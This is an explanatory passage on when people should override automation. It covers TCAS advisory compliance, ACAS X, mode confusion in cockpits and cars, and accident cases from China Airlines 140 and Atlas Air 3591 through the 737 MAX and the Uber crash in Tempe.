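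EUROCONTROL estimated from the survey that pilots do not follow about 11% of advisories. Earlier estimates ranged from 1%, based on a keyword search of incident reports, to 35%, from a study that counted flying at the wrong vertical speed as a failure. The survey figure is close to the 10% of responses in the radar study that the lenient method classes as absent or opposite. The match may be a coincidence, but it would make sense if pilots remember deciding to ignore an advisory and do not realise when they have followed one too weakly.

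Above 29,000 feet, about three-quarters of the responses to advisories to climb or descend were too weak by the strict method. Pilots seeing the other aircraft cannot explain all the refusals, because those refusals should be concentrated at low altitude, where aircraft close on each other more slowly and pilots are more likely to spot traffic.

### What a pilot can know that TCAS does not

Pilots who refuse advisories can reasonably argue that many are unnecessary. In an analysis of US radar data, 51% of advisories came when the aircraft were already safely separated in height, so a pilot who ignored one of these did no harm.

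Pilots also have some information that TCAS lacks, most clearly the height at which they intend to stop climbing. Suppose one aircraft is climbing quickly to 35,000 feet and another is level at 36,000. TCAS projects the climb onwards and predicts a collision, although the climbing pilot plans to level off 1,000 feet below the other aircraft. About 65% of the first advisories in the European study were instructions to level off, which typically arise in this way. The pilot is usually right that there is no danger, but not if they have misread the clearance or set the wrong height in the autopilot.

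Seeing the other aircraft is a much weaker reason to override an advisory. The Tupolev's crew saw the Boeing almost a minute before the collision. At the time of the resolution advisory, the Boeing appeared about 2.3 milliradians across, roughly a quarter of the width of a full moon. The BFU concluded that neither crew could safely judge the other aircraft's height or path against a dark sky. In daylight, a pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft. Even with the right one in sight, a pilot cannot see whether its crew are about to climb or descend, whereas TCAS has already coordinated the two manoeuvres.

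Wrongly refusing an advisory is also much worse than following an unnecessary one, which usually means a few hundred feet of deviation and a call to the controller. If wrongly refusing is 1,000 times as bad on average, a pilot should refuse only when more than 99.9% sure that the advisory is unnecessary. However, under version 7.0, some pilots who followed an advisory flew through their assigned height and set off another advisory in an aircraft above or below. Frequent unnecessary advisories may also teach pilots to distrust later ones.

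Pilots' and controllers' associations called the trend in the first edition of the radar study "alarming" and insisted that pilots always follow advisories, FlightGlobal reported. To reduce needless advisories, the controllers' association also asked controllers not to tell pilots to hold a high rate of climb or descent right up to their assigned height, because this triggers advisories to level off.

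### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

On a conventional airliner, the pilot has to disconnect the autopilot and fly the advisory by hand. With Airbus's AP/FD TCAS, the autopilot flies the advisory itself if it is on. If it is off, the flight director, a set of guidance bars on the pilot's main display, shows how to move the nose.

The pilot can still disconnect the autopilot and fly another path, but if the crew spend ten seconds arguing, the aircraft will now follow the advice in the meantime. An autopilot can also start sooner. Beginning the manoeuvre after one second instead of five would add about 100 feet of separation, because a climb at 1,500 feet per minute covers 25 feet every second.

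Such a system would help most with slow, weak or absent responses, which under the lenient method are far more common in the radar data than opposite ones. It would help less with a crew who had decided to trust a controller. The Tupolev's captain could have disconnected it, but he would have had to do so deliberately while the aircraft was already climbing.

EUROCONTROL compared possible safeguards across a range of scenarios and identified the automatic function as the only one in the cockpit that could limit the consequences once a crew was failing to follow an advisory correctly. EUROCONTROL based this judgement on the function's design and not on measured results. The radar study doesn't show whether the function helps either. By the lenient method, crews of the Airbus A320 family followed 61% of advisories and crews of later Boeing 737s followed 54%, but Michalski and Drozdowski saw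 no clear difference between the two manufacturers and did not separate Airbuses that had the function from those that did not.

A related function aims to prevent the resolution advisory. After a traffic advisory, the autopilot slows the climb or descent as the aircraft nears its selected height. This uses the pilot's knowledge of where the aircraft will level off, without leaving the pilot to decide whether to ignore TCAS.

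### Computing better advice with ACAS X

TCAS chooses its advice by projecting the aircraft's paths forward and applying rules that engineers wrote by hand. For ACAS X, its planned successor, engineers instead specify how aircraft are likely to move and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer works out the best advice for every situation in the model.

The situation, or state *s*, includes the difference in height, both vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft are dangerously close horizontally, and any advisory already in force. Each possible piece of advice *a*, including none, has an immediate cost *C*(*s*, *a*). A near collision has a very high cost, while issuing or reversing an advisory has a small one. The model also gives the probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that the encounter will be in state *s*′ a moment later. The lowest expected cost from any state is then

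*J*(*s*) = minimum over *a* of [ *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *J*(*s*′) ]

The computer solves this backwards from the moment the aircraft are closest and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system only has to look up the answer, averaging over nearby states because its measurements are uncertain.

In an invented example, a collision-avoidance system assigns a penalty of 1 to an advisory and 1,000 to a collision, then chooses the option with the lower expected penalty. With 40 seconds left, the chance of collision is 0.05% if the system waits a little longer and 0.02% if it advises now. Ignoring the penalty for any later advisory, the expected penalty is 0.5 for waiting and 1.2 for advising, so the system waits. With 25 seconds left, the chances are 0.4% and 0.1%. The expected penalties are now 4 and 2, so the system issues the advisory.

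In simulations during its development, ACAS X issued fewer unnecessary advisories than TCAS and resulted in a lower risk of collision. Fewer unnecessary advisories would weaken one of the main reasons pilots refuse to follow them, but the simulations used simulated pilots, so they cannot show whether real pilots would become more willing to comply.

The advice also depends on the accuracy of the model, which has to include an assumption about how the pilot will respond. A table built on the assumption of a prompt response may delay an advisory until only a prompt response would work. Engineers can allow for slow or absent responses, but the system will then tend to issue advisories earlier and more often, which brings back some of the unnecessary ones. Having the autopilot fly the advisory reduces this trade-off because its response is much more predictable than a pilot's.

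## Mode confusion

A TCAS advisory is a spoken instruction, so a pilot who rejects it knows what it was. An autopilot or a car's driving assistance mostly acts without announcing what it is doing, and a person who overrides it may be wrong about what it was doing. *Mode confusion* means acting on a wrong belief about which mode a system is in or what that mode does. A person with this wrong belief fails at the second step of an override, understanding the mode, and then bases the later steps on the mistake.

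### How belief and machine drift apart

An automatic system can be described as a state machine: a set of modes, with rules for which event moves the system from one mode to another. The person supervising it has a second state machine in mind. If *m* is the actual mode and *b* is the mode the person believes the system is in, each event updates them separately:

new *m* = F(*m*, what happened)

new *b* = G(*b*, what the person noticed)

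A person's belief about which mode the system is in can become wrong even if it starts out correct. The system may change mode by itself on reaching a target or a limit, or somebody may press a switch by accident. In both cases the person keeps the old belief unless the display corrects it, and a small change of lettering on a screen may not be enough. The person can also see everything that happened and still be wrong about the mode, because the rules they have in mind differ from the machine's.

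Suppose a car has three modes. In "speed only", it keeps its speed and its distance from the car in front. In "speed and steering", it also follows the lane. The table shows which mode each event leads to.

| Event | From off | From speed only | From speed and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver presses the assistance button | Speed only | Speed and steering | Off |
| Driver turns the wheel firmly | Off | Speed only | Speed only |
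| Driver brakes | Off | Off | Off |
| Lane markings fade | Off | Speed only | Speed only |

Now suppose the driver's knee knocks the wheel.

| What happens | Actual mode | Mode the driver believes |
|---|---|---|
| The driver presses the button twice | Speed and steering | Speed and steering |
| A knee knocks the wheel | Speed only | Speed and steering |
| The road runs straight for a few seconds | Speed only | Speed and steering |
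| The road bends | Speed only, so the car goes straight on | Speed and steering, so the driver waits for it to turn |

On a straight road, the two modes feel almost the same, and the steady speed makes it seem that the assistance is still working. At 30 m/s on a bend with a radius of 500 m, a car that continues straight drifts 0.9 m sideways in the first second, enough to reach the edge of a typical lane before a surprised driver reacts.

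The same error can also produce an unwanted action. If the driver presses the button once to switch everything off, the car starts steering instead.

### What pilots knew about their autopilots

Researchers first studied mode errors in devices such as word processors, which change mode only when the user does something. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that cockpit automation had made the problem worse because it also changes mode by itself. A pilot therefore needs *mode awareness*, the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. Without it, a pilot may do the wrong thing or fail to act.

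One example is a 1990 crash at Bangalore, India. The aircraft was in "open descent" mode, in which the engines idle and the autopilot holds the speed by lowering the nose. Pilots could enter this mode in at least three ways, including by selecting a lower altitude while within 200 feet of the previous target altitude, which contributed to the accident. The same action a little earlier would not have changed the mode. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover from idle.

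Sarter and Woods then tested 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service, and six were finishing their training on it. Each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco while the researchers introduced problems and asked questions.

| Task or question | Result |
|---|---|
| Abandon a take-off at 40 knots | 4 of 20 disconnected the automatic throttle at once; the other 16 did not mention it |
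| Say at what height the go-around mode becomes available | 5 of 20 knew |
| Leave the automatic approach mode | 3 of 20 knew all three ways; 7 knew none |
| Notice the loss of the signal guiding the descent | Some took several minutes, although they were looking at the display |

The first result is the most relevant to overrides. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle keeps pushing the levers towards take-off thrust, so if a pilot pulls them back to abort the take-off and then lets go, the engines speed up again. Three of the 16 pilots remembered this when the researchers prompted them. Sarter and Woods call this "inert" knowledge, facts that a pilot can recite but does not use when they matter.

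Experienced pilots made some errors less often than trainees. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once without switching on a mode that would follow it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the experienced pilots also had gaps in their knowledge, which seldom showed up on the routine flights where they had gained their experience.

The study can't show how often these gaps cause trouble in service, because the researchers designed the flight around known weak points and some results are answers to questions rather than actions under pressure.

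### China Airlines 140

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya with the copilot flying by hand. At about 1,000 feet, he accidentally triggered the go-around mode, which pilots use to abandon a landing and climb away. Thrust increased and the aircraft rose above its approach path, according to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*. The copilot pushed the controls forward to descend, and the crew then engaged the autopilot with go-around mode still active.

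When the copilot pushed on the control column, the autopilot responded by trimming nose-up. The column moved only the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail, while the autopilot tilted the whole horizontal tail, which has a stronger effect. When the crew finally disconnected the autopilot, the nose-up trim remained. The aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

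If the crew had left the autopilot alone, the aircraft would have climbed away from the runway, and they could have tried the landing again. This was therefore a harmful override by the definition used here, even though the autopilot was not doing what the crew wanted. They reasonably wanted to continue the landing, and they could probably have done so by disconnecting the autopilot before pushing.

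Two similar events ended less badly. *Rapid Descent and Crash into Water* (2020), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, describes an A300 captain who accidentally triggered the same mode while approaching Helsinki in 1989. The crew immediately retrimmed the aircraft and recovered. In 1994, a DC-9 crew triggered a go-around at 120 feet over Kajaani, Finland, and landed anyway. The aircraft had too much thrust and speed, ran off the runway and was badly damaged.

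Airbus already had a modification that would disconnect the A300's autopilot if the pilot pushed hard on the controls during a go-around. It had recommended the change but not required it, and China Airlines planned to make it when the computers next needed repair. According to FlightGlobal, the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission criticised the design of the flight control computers as well as the crew and their training.

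### AirAsia 8501 and Air France 447

On 28 December 2014, the crew of AirAsia flight 8501 switched off part of the automation to clear a fault, whereas the crew at Nagoya had opposed the automation with their control inputs.

The Airbus A320 had a cracked solder joint in the system that limits how far the rudder can move. DW reports that this had caused 23 malfunctions in the previous year and four more on the last flight. Each produced a caution in the cockpit. The prescribed response was to reset two computers in turn with switches on the overhead panel. According to *A320, en-route Karimata Strait Indonesia, 2014*, the crew responded to the fourth caution by pulling the computers' circuit breakers and pushing them back in. The captain had seen an engineer do this on the ground three days earlier.

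In flight, however, it disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and neither computer returned to normal. The flight controls dropped from "normal law" to "alternate law", which removed the envelope protection that keeps an A320 from stalling even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back.

The rudder had also moved two degrees to the left, and the aircraft rolled to a bank of 54 degrees. Flying's *AirAsia QZ8501 Crash* reports that nine seconds passed before anyone touched the controls. The first officer then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled. Payload Asia reports that the captain ordered him to "pull down", which could mean lowering the nose or pulling the stick back.

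If the crew had left the computers alone, the aircraft would very probably have flown on with a recurring caution, since the earlier faults had not caused an accident. Resetting the computers was therefore a harmful override. But once the autopilot was off and the aircraft was rolling, somebody had to fly it by hand to keep it safe. In the official findings, as The Jakarta Post (2015) reproduces them, the investigators were cautious about the cause of the reset, writing that the flight recorder showed signs "similar to" those of circuit breakers being reset. They also asked Airbus to find a better way for pilots to handle repeated cautions, according to AIN's *Faulty Rudder Control, Pilots' Response Led to AirAsia Crash* (2015).

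Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, ended in a similar stall but began without an override. Ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected by itself, and the controls switched to alternate law. One pilot then pulled the nose up. AirlineGeeks' *Final Report of Air Asia Crash Leaves Questions on Pilot Ability* (2015) notes that the crew did not know the aircraft was stalling. The stall warning added to the confusion by going silent when the measured speed became very low and starting again when the pilots lowered the nose. The crew had to take over because the autopilot disconnected, so the crash is evidence about handovers, not about whether they should have left the automation on.

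### Atlas Air 3591

On 23 February 2019, an Atlas Air Boeing 767 cargo plane was descending towards Houston on autopilot. The crew expected it to level off at 3,000 feet. The first officer, who was flying, was probably holding the speedbrake lever, as company procedure required. In light turbulence, his wrist or watch probably struck the nearby go-around switch. The times and actions in the table come from the NTSB.

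| Time | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 12:38:31 | Go-around mode comes on at about 6,300 feet | Neither pilot mentions it |
| 12:38:36 | Thrust is increasing and the nose is rising to 4° above level | The first officer probably retracts the speedbrakes, then starts to push the nose down |
| 12:38:44 | Descending and accelerating | The first officer says "oh", then "whoa" |
| 12:38:46 | Dive steepening | The captain starts to pull while the first officer keeps pushing |
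| 12:38:51 | Flying much too fast to be near a stall | The first officer exclaims "stall" |
| 12:38:56 | About 3,000 feet, nose 49° below level, probably just leaving cloud | The captain asks what is happening; both pilots probably start to pull |
| 12:39:03 | More than 400 knots, nose still 20° below level | The recording ends |

All three people on board died. The early seconds closely fit the model of two state machines. Levelling off would also have increased thrust and raised the nose slightly, so the first signs of the go-around matched what the crew were waiting for. Retracting the speedbrakes was the right action for levelling off, but the aircraft was still more than 3,000 feet above the altitude where it should have done so.

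A physical illusion then made the error much worse. The inner ear cannot distinguish forward acceleration from tilting backwards. The forward acceleration peaked at 0.27 g, which under normal gravity feels like a backward tilt of about 15 degrees (the angle whose tangent is 0.27). Pushing the nose down also makes the pilot feel lighter, which strengthens the illusion. If the push halved the apparent weight, the same acceleration would feel like a tilt of about 28 degrees. In cloud, the first officer had no visible horizon to check the feeling against, and so had more and more reason to push harder.

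If nobody had touched the controls, the autopilot would have held the speed and climbed at 2,000 feet per minute or more, leaving the aircraft perhaps 1,000 feet higher after those 32 seconds. The climb would have carried some risk, because the controller had asked the crew to descend quickly to pass beneath departing traffic. But the controller and the pilots would have had time to deal with that, and the automation was not faulty, unlike the 737 MAX's.

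A US database of voluntary reports contained 11 cases between 1990 and 2017 in which crews on other types of aircraft accidentally selected go-around mode. Every crew corrected the situation, though one Boeing 747 came close to a stall first. The reports come only from crews who survived and chose to submit them, so they can't be used to calculate a rate, but they suggest that being in the wrong mode seldom causes a crash by itself.

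Knowing the mode is not enough either. The NTSB lists seven earlier airliner accidents involving this kind of illusion, which together killed 529 people. Several of those crews had deliberately chosen to go around.

### Automatic ground avoidance for airliners

Because these accidents kept happening despite recommendations on training and displays, the NTSB asked the FAA to convene a panel on the risks and benefits of adapting the military's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) for airliners. The panel would publish its findings. The FAA's 2024 certification roadmap for such systems covers small aircraft but not airliners.

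The Atlas accident shows why such a system might help. The 767 had a terrain warning system, but according to the manufacturer's simulation, it would not have sounded before the recording ended. The aircraft was falling so fast that the software rejected some of the height readings as implausible.

An airliner cannot pull 5 g. By a rough calculation, one descending at 45 degrees and 400 knots loses about 2,500 feet while levelling out at 2.5 g, a typical design limit, or about 3,000 feet if the pull takes an extra second to build up. The system would therefore have had to act slightly before the Atlas crew started to pull, and acting early increases the number of unneeded manoeuvres.

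The other difficulty is how to let the pilot cancel the pull-up. In the 1998 F-16 system, pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force cancelled it. The Atlas first officer was pushing with more than 25 pounds, so an airliner system with the same rule would have let him cancel the pull-up with the same push that made it necessary. A separate switch would be harder to trigger by reflex, but a pilot with good reason to cancel the pull-up would take longer to do so.

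### Cars that stop steering

In 1972, an airline crew made an error much like the one in the driving example. Stanton and Marsden, in *From Fly-by-Wire to Drive-by-Wire*, describe an Eastern Air Lines jet that descended into the Florida Everglades after somebody accidentally disconnected the autopilot. The crew were busy with a minor fault and did not notice for some time.

In cars, the most direct evidence comes from an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed in 2024. In 111 of the 467 crashes it judged relevant, almost a quarter, the driver had inadvertently switched off Autosteer, the steering function, and the car had left the road. NHTSA found that Autosteer resisted the driver's attempts to steer and then switched off if the driver persisted. Other manufacturers' systems paused while the driver steered and resumed afterwards.

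Many of these drivers were probably making a small correction, which supervising drivers are supposed to do. The override was harmless, but the drivers did not realise that it had ended the steering assistance. The figures exclude accidental disengagements that did not lead to a crash, so they cannot be used to calculate the risk per disengagement. The word "inadvertently" also reflects the investigators' judgement of what drivers intended.

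A driver can cancel one automated function while another continues. In 2019 a Tesla with Autopilot on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and killed a pedestrian. The driver was reaching for a dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. He testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. In August 2025 a jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to the driver, whom Tesla had blamed alone. A verdict about liability is weak evidence of what caused the driver's belief, but the case fits a pattern in which normal steering can lead drivers to expect that automatic braking will continue too.

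Some drivers are unsure what their cars can do. A 2018 survey by McDonald, Carney and McGhee found that, for some functions, 20% of drivers did not know whether their car had them. The names of functions can also be ambiguous. "Lane keeping" may mean that the car steers continuously, steers only when the driver strays, or just sounds a warning. Adaptive cruise control may have one minimum speed for switching on and another for staying on, so it can switch off without any action by the driver when the car slows in traffic.

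### Whether the term blames people for bad design

Critics object that the term "mode confusion" blames the operator for a designer's decision to make one switch do several things. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes a common pattern in which organisations blame an accident on erratic individuals who undermined an otherwise working system, and then tend to stop looking for causes.

The accidents give this objection a good deal of support. At Nagoya, the manufacturer knew about the problem and had a modification for it. On the Atlas flight, company procedure put the first officer's hand beside the go-around switch. Carelessness is a poor explanation for more than a hundred drivers making the same mistake with one steering system.

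Even so, the individual pilot can matter. The Atlas first officer had repeatedly failed or struggled in training at several airlines, and had concealed part of that record. His instructors said he reacted impulsively to unexpected events. The NTSB named his response as the probable cause. It also faulted the captain's monitoring, the industry's selection of pilots and the FAA's delay in setting up a database of pilot records.

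*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, better defines a mode error as one that requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that treats the same input differently in different modes. Under that definition, investigators who find mode confusion still have to explain why the machine had those modes and why the person could not tell them apart.

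### How well the remedies work

Removing modes is the most direct remedy, because it leaves fewer to confuse. Sarter and Woods recommend it but note that customers want different features and that different conditions call for different methods of control. The less experienced pilots they studied were already simplifying the system by using one familiar mode in many situations, even when another would have suited better. No experiment covered here compares accident rates with more and fewer modes, so the case for this remedy rests mainly on logic.

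Designers can also remove a dangerous transition while keeping the modes. If a nudge of the wheel only pauses the automated steering, and it resumes when the driver relaxes, a driver who believes it is still on will soon be right again. NHTSA's tests show that manufacturers can build cars this way. But a driver who wants the steering off must do something more deliberate.

Announcing the mode more clearly has had mixed results. On the Atlas flight, green letters for the go-around mode appeared in front of both pilots, with a temporary box around them to mark the change, and neither pilot noticed. The NTSB cites earlier research in which pilots also missed displayed mode changes, especially unexpected ones. In Sarter and Woods's study, some pilots took minutes to notice that an indication had disappeared. Sarter and Woods suggest using sound or touch because a pilot's eyes are often busy,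 but their study did not test this.

More alerts may not be enough in cars either. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings and controls to Autopilot, partly because drivers might not recognise when it was off. Four months later, NHTSA began reviewing whether the changes were adequate, after crashes in cars that already had them.

The system could also ask for confirmation before it changes mode, which would catch many accidental selections. But a pilot who needs to go around at 120 feet has no time to answer a question, and crews would have to confirm hundreds of routine changes for every accidental one. People who see a prompt that often tend to stop reading it.

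Training changes what people know. The experienced pilots' lower rate of forgotten mode selections is consistent with that, although they also differed from the trainees in other ways. It is harder to show that training prevents accidents. The US airline accident rate fell to a very low level around the time that airlines began teaching crews about automation, but the airlines were also installing better terrain warnings. An FAA working group that reviewed decades of experience reported in 2013 that mode confusion persisted, and recommended simpler modes and more practice at flying by hand. Barshi, a NASA researcher, writes that people still struggle to supervise automation.

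Drivers get much less training than pilots. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) and Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) found that even simple introductory advice had lasting effects on how drivers saw and used automation. Neither result shows that advice prevents a crash when a mode changes unexpectedly. Someone who rents or borrows a car may also start driving without getting any advice.

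## When the automation is wrong and a person must correct it

In most accidents that involve mode confusion, the automation does what its designers intended and people misunderstand it. The case for keeping an override rests mainly on events in which the automation itself creates a danger that a person has to stop. Three of the best-documented examples come from aviation, and all began with false readings of the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. An aircraft stalls if this angle gets too large, so some flight control software lowers the nose when a sensor shows a high value. If that value is wrong, the software pushes the aircraft towards the ground even though it was flying normally.

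### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending short bursts of false values. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport accident investigator, the flight control computers compared all three units and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two suddenly differed from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This filtered out a single false spike, but the computers could accept a false angle of attack if another spike came 1.2 seconds after the first.

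The crew had two minutes between the first false data and the first dive. The autopilot disconnected by itself, and stall and overspeed warnings sounded. The captain's speed and altitude readings were fluctuating, but the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady, so the captain flew by those.

Then the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below level. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It then responded normally, and he stopped the descent after it had lost 690 feet. A smaller dive followed less than three minutes later. The first dive threw unbelted people against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were hurt.

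The false command lasted less than two seconds, and the captain's controls began to work at about the time it ended, so he should not be credited with overpowering the computers. The ATSB thought it very unlikely that this flaw could have led to anything worse.

The crew probably did more for safety by working out which instruments to trust. A pilot who believed the stall warnings might have pushed the nose down in level flight. The crew could not stop the fault. Maintenance staff on the ground suggested switching off one of the flight control computers, but this did not affect the warnings. The captain therefore flew by hand for the rest of the flight and landed at the nearest suitable airport, in case the aircraft dived again.

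Airbus later redesigned the software. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which the flaw had changed an aircraft's path, and Airbus's reviews, simulations and tests had not found it. Strauch argued for keeping people in control because of faults like this, which neither designers nor regulators anticipate.

### Lufthansa 1829

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was climbing away from Bilbao, Spain, when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in position at about 4.5 degrees. The flight computers were designed to reject a sensor that disagreed with the others. Because two were stuck at nearly the same value, the computers eventually rejected the one that still worked, according to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator.

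The A321's envelope protection lowers the nose when the angle of attack passes a threshold, and that threshold falls as the aircraft flies faster. With a frozen angle-of-attack reading, acceleration alone could therefore trigger the protection. The pilots saw the warning band on their speed display rising unusually fast, which suggested they were getting too slow. The co-pilot reduced the rate of climb to let the aircraft speed up. That would have been sensible if the reading had been correct, but the extra speed lowered the threshold further.

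He then disconnected the autopilot, and the nose dropped. With the autopilot on, the protection takes over only when the reading is one degree above the threshold, and the frozen reading was 0.3 degrees above it. Disconnecting the autopilot therefore caused the dive, although further acceleration would probably have caused it anyway.

The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. After about 45 seconds, the commander took over and pulled the stick fully back, and the aircraft levelled off near 27,000 feet, about 4,000 feet below where the trouble began.

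His pull worked because the protection still left him some control. With the protection active, the stick sets a target angle of attack. At the start of the dive, releasing the stick set a target of 4.2 degrees, and pulling it fully back set one of 5.8 degrees. The computers compared the target with the frozen reading of 4.5 degrees, so only a target above 4.5 would raise the nose. Both targets fall as speed rises. If the full-back target had dropped below 4.5 degrees, no stick position would have raised the nose. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0135R3* (2018) describes this worst case, in which even a full pull cannot stop the dive.

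The crew held the stick more than halfway back while they looked for a fix. Their handbook had no suitable procedure, and resetting two computers did not help. They exchanged text messages with Lufthansa's technicians, who had received the sensor values automatically. The technicians first suggested switching off the third air data unit if necessary, but that unit was connected to the working sensor. Switching it off changed nothing, so the crew turned it back on. About a quarter of an hour later, the technicians realised that the other two sensors might be frozen. The crew switched off the second unit 55 minutes after the dive began. This removed the protection, so they no longer had to keep pulling on the stick. The autopilot worked again, and they landed safely 50 minutes later.

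EASA (2012) had already issued a procedure for blocked sensors on some aircraft of the same family. It required pilots to switch off two of the three air data units if pulling the stick fully back did not stop the nose from dropping. A month after the Lufthansa incident, EASA made a similar procedure compulsory across the family, and it later ordered airlines to replace the susceptible sensors.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

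Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps (the panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing) fully retracted. It took its angle-of-attack reading from one sensor at a time, and if the reading passed a threshold, it tilted the horizontal tail to lower the nose.

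Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the tail again five seconds after they released the switches. To stop it permanently, they had to use two cutout switches that disconnected the tail's electric motor, and then trim the aircraft by turning a separate wheel by hand.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares three flights on which a faulty sensor triggered MCAS.

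| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the first crash | Countered several nose-down movements, noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and used the cutout switches | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Countered more than 20 movements with the trim switches, the last few only partly | Crashed, killing all 189 people on board |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Used the cutout switches after the second movement, with the nose still trimmed down, but apparently switched the motor back on | Crashed, killing all 157 people on board |

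The two Lion Air flights are close to an experiment because they had the same aircraft and the same fault but different crews. On the earlier flight, the captain turned the motor back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and switched the motor off again. He learned from this which system was causing the trouble.

The crew of Lion Air 610 came close to a similar discovery. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which disabled MCAS, but it started again after they retracted the flaps. They had no good way to interpret this because Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

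The Ethiopian crew knew about the cutout switches, which turn off the electric trim motor, and after the first crash the FAA had told pilots to leave the motor off for the rest of the flight. But the switches did not undo the trim that MCAS had already applied, so the pilots had to keep pulling hard to stay level. As at Nagoya in 1994, the aircraft was still in a dangerous state after the crew stopped the automation. About 32 seconds before impact, the Ethiopian pilots made two brief electric trim inputs, which would have worked only if they had turned the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again.

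### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Under the FAA's guidance, Boeing could assume that a pilot would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail, counter it with normal use of the controls and follow the procedure for a runaway tail motor. It therefore classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". A more severe class would have meant stricter design requirements.

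Boeing tested the failure in a simulator by making the tail move as MCAS would have moved it, but the NTSB found that Boeing had not simulated the faulty sensor behind the movement. On the real flights, that sensor also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and it set off alerts that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to decide which problem to deal with first, and the procedures for several of the alerts would not have stopped MCAS.

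Boeing also allowed pilots little time to respond. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* says that Boeing eventually settled on a response within four seconds, which was one of the factors behind the "major" classification. According to CBS News, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator test and judged the result "catastrophic". The first MCAS movement on Lion Air 610 lasted ten seconds. If the rate was steady, a pilot who reacted after four seconds would have stopped it 40% of the way through, and one who took ten would have had to reverse all of it.

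None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the one that landed safely. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. It asked the FAA to have manufacturers take every possible alert into account, and to develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots. It also wanted cockpit systems that show crews which action is most urgent.

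Boeing and the FAA suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, treats that as evidence that the regulations were at fault.

The MAX is therefore evidence that automation should have an override, but that designers should not rely on it to make a system safe. Without the cutout switches, the earlier Lion Air flight might also have crashed. But Boeing had accepted a less reliable system partly because it expected pilots to counteract its failures, and they succeeded on only one of three flights.

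### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The main account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table also includes times from the investigation as reported in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* and by The Nation Thailand.

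| Time relative to impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s before | The system detects Herzberg; the car is travelling at about 45 mph |
| 1.2 s before | The system identifies a bicycle moving into the car's path |
| About 1 s before | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.02 s before | The operator starts to steer left |
| Impact | The car is travelling at 39 mph |
| 0.72 s after | The operator starts to brake |

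The system tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without predicting where she was going. Each time it changed its classification of her, it treated her as a new object and discarded her previous path, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

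Two design decisions then delayed or prevented hard braking. Uber's engineers had added "action suppression", a one-second delay before any hard braking or swerving, to avoid extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The system also would not brake hard when doing so could no longer prevent a collision, even though it could have made the collision less severe. Uber left braking in that situation to the operator. Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality* reported, from the NTSB's preliminary findings, that the system was not designed to alert her when it calculated that emergency braking was necessary.

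Braking with 1.2 seconds left, when the car was about 21 m from the point of impact, could have made the crash much less severe. If the brakes had taken 0.6 seconds to reach a full 8 m/s², the car would have hit Herzberg at roughly 18 mph, with about a fifth of the energy it had before braking. This is a rough estimate, and it doesn't show that she would have survived.

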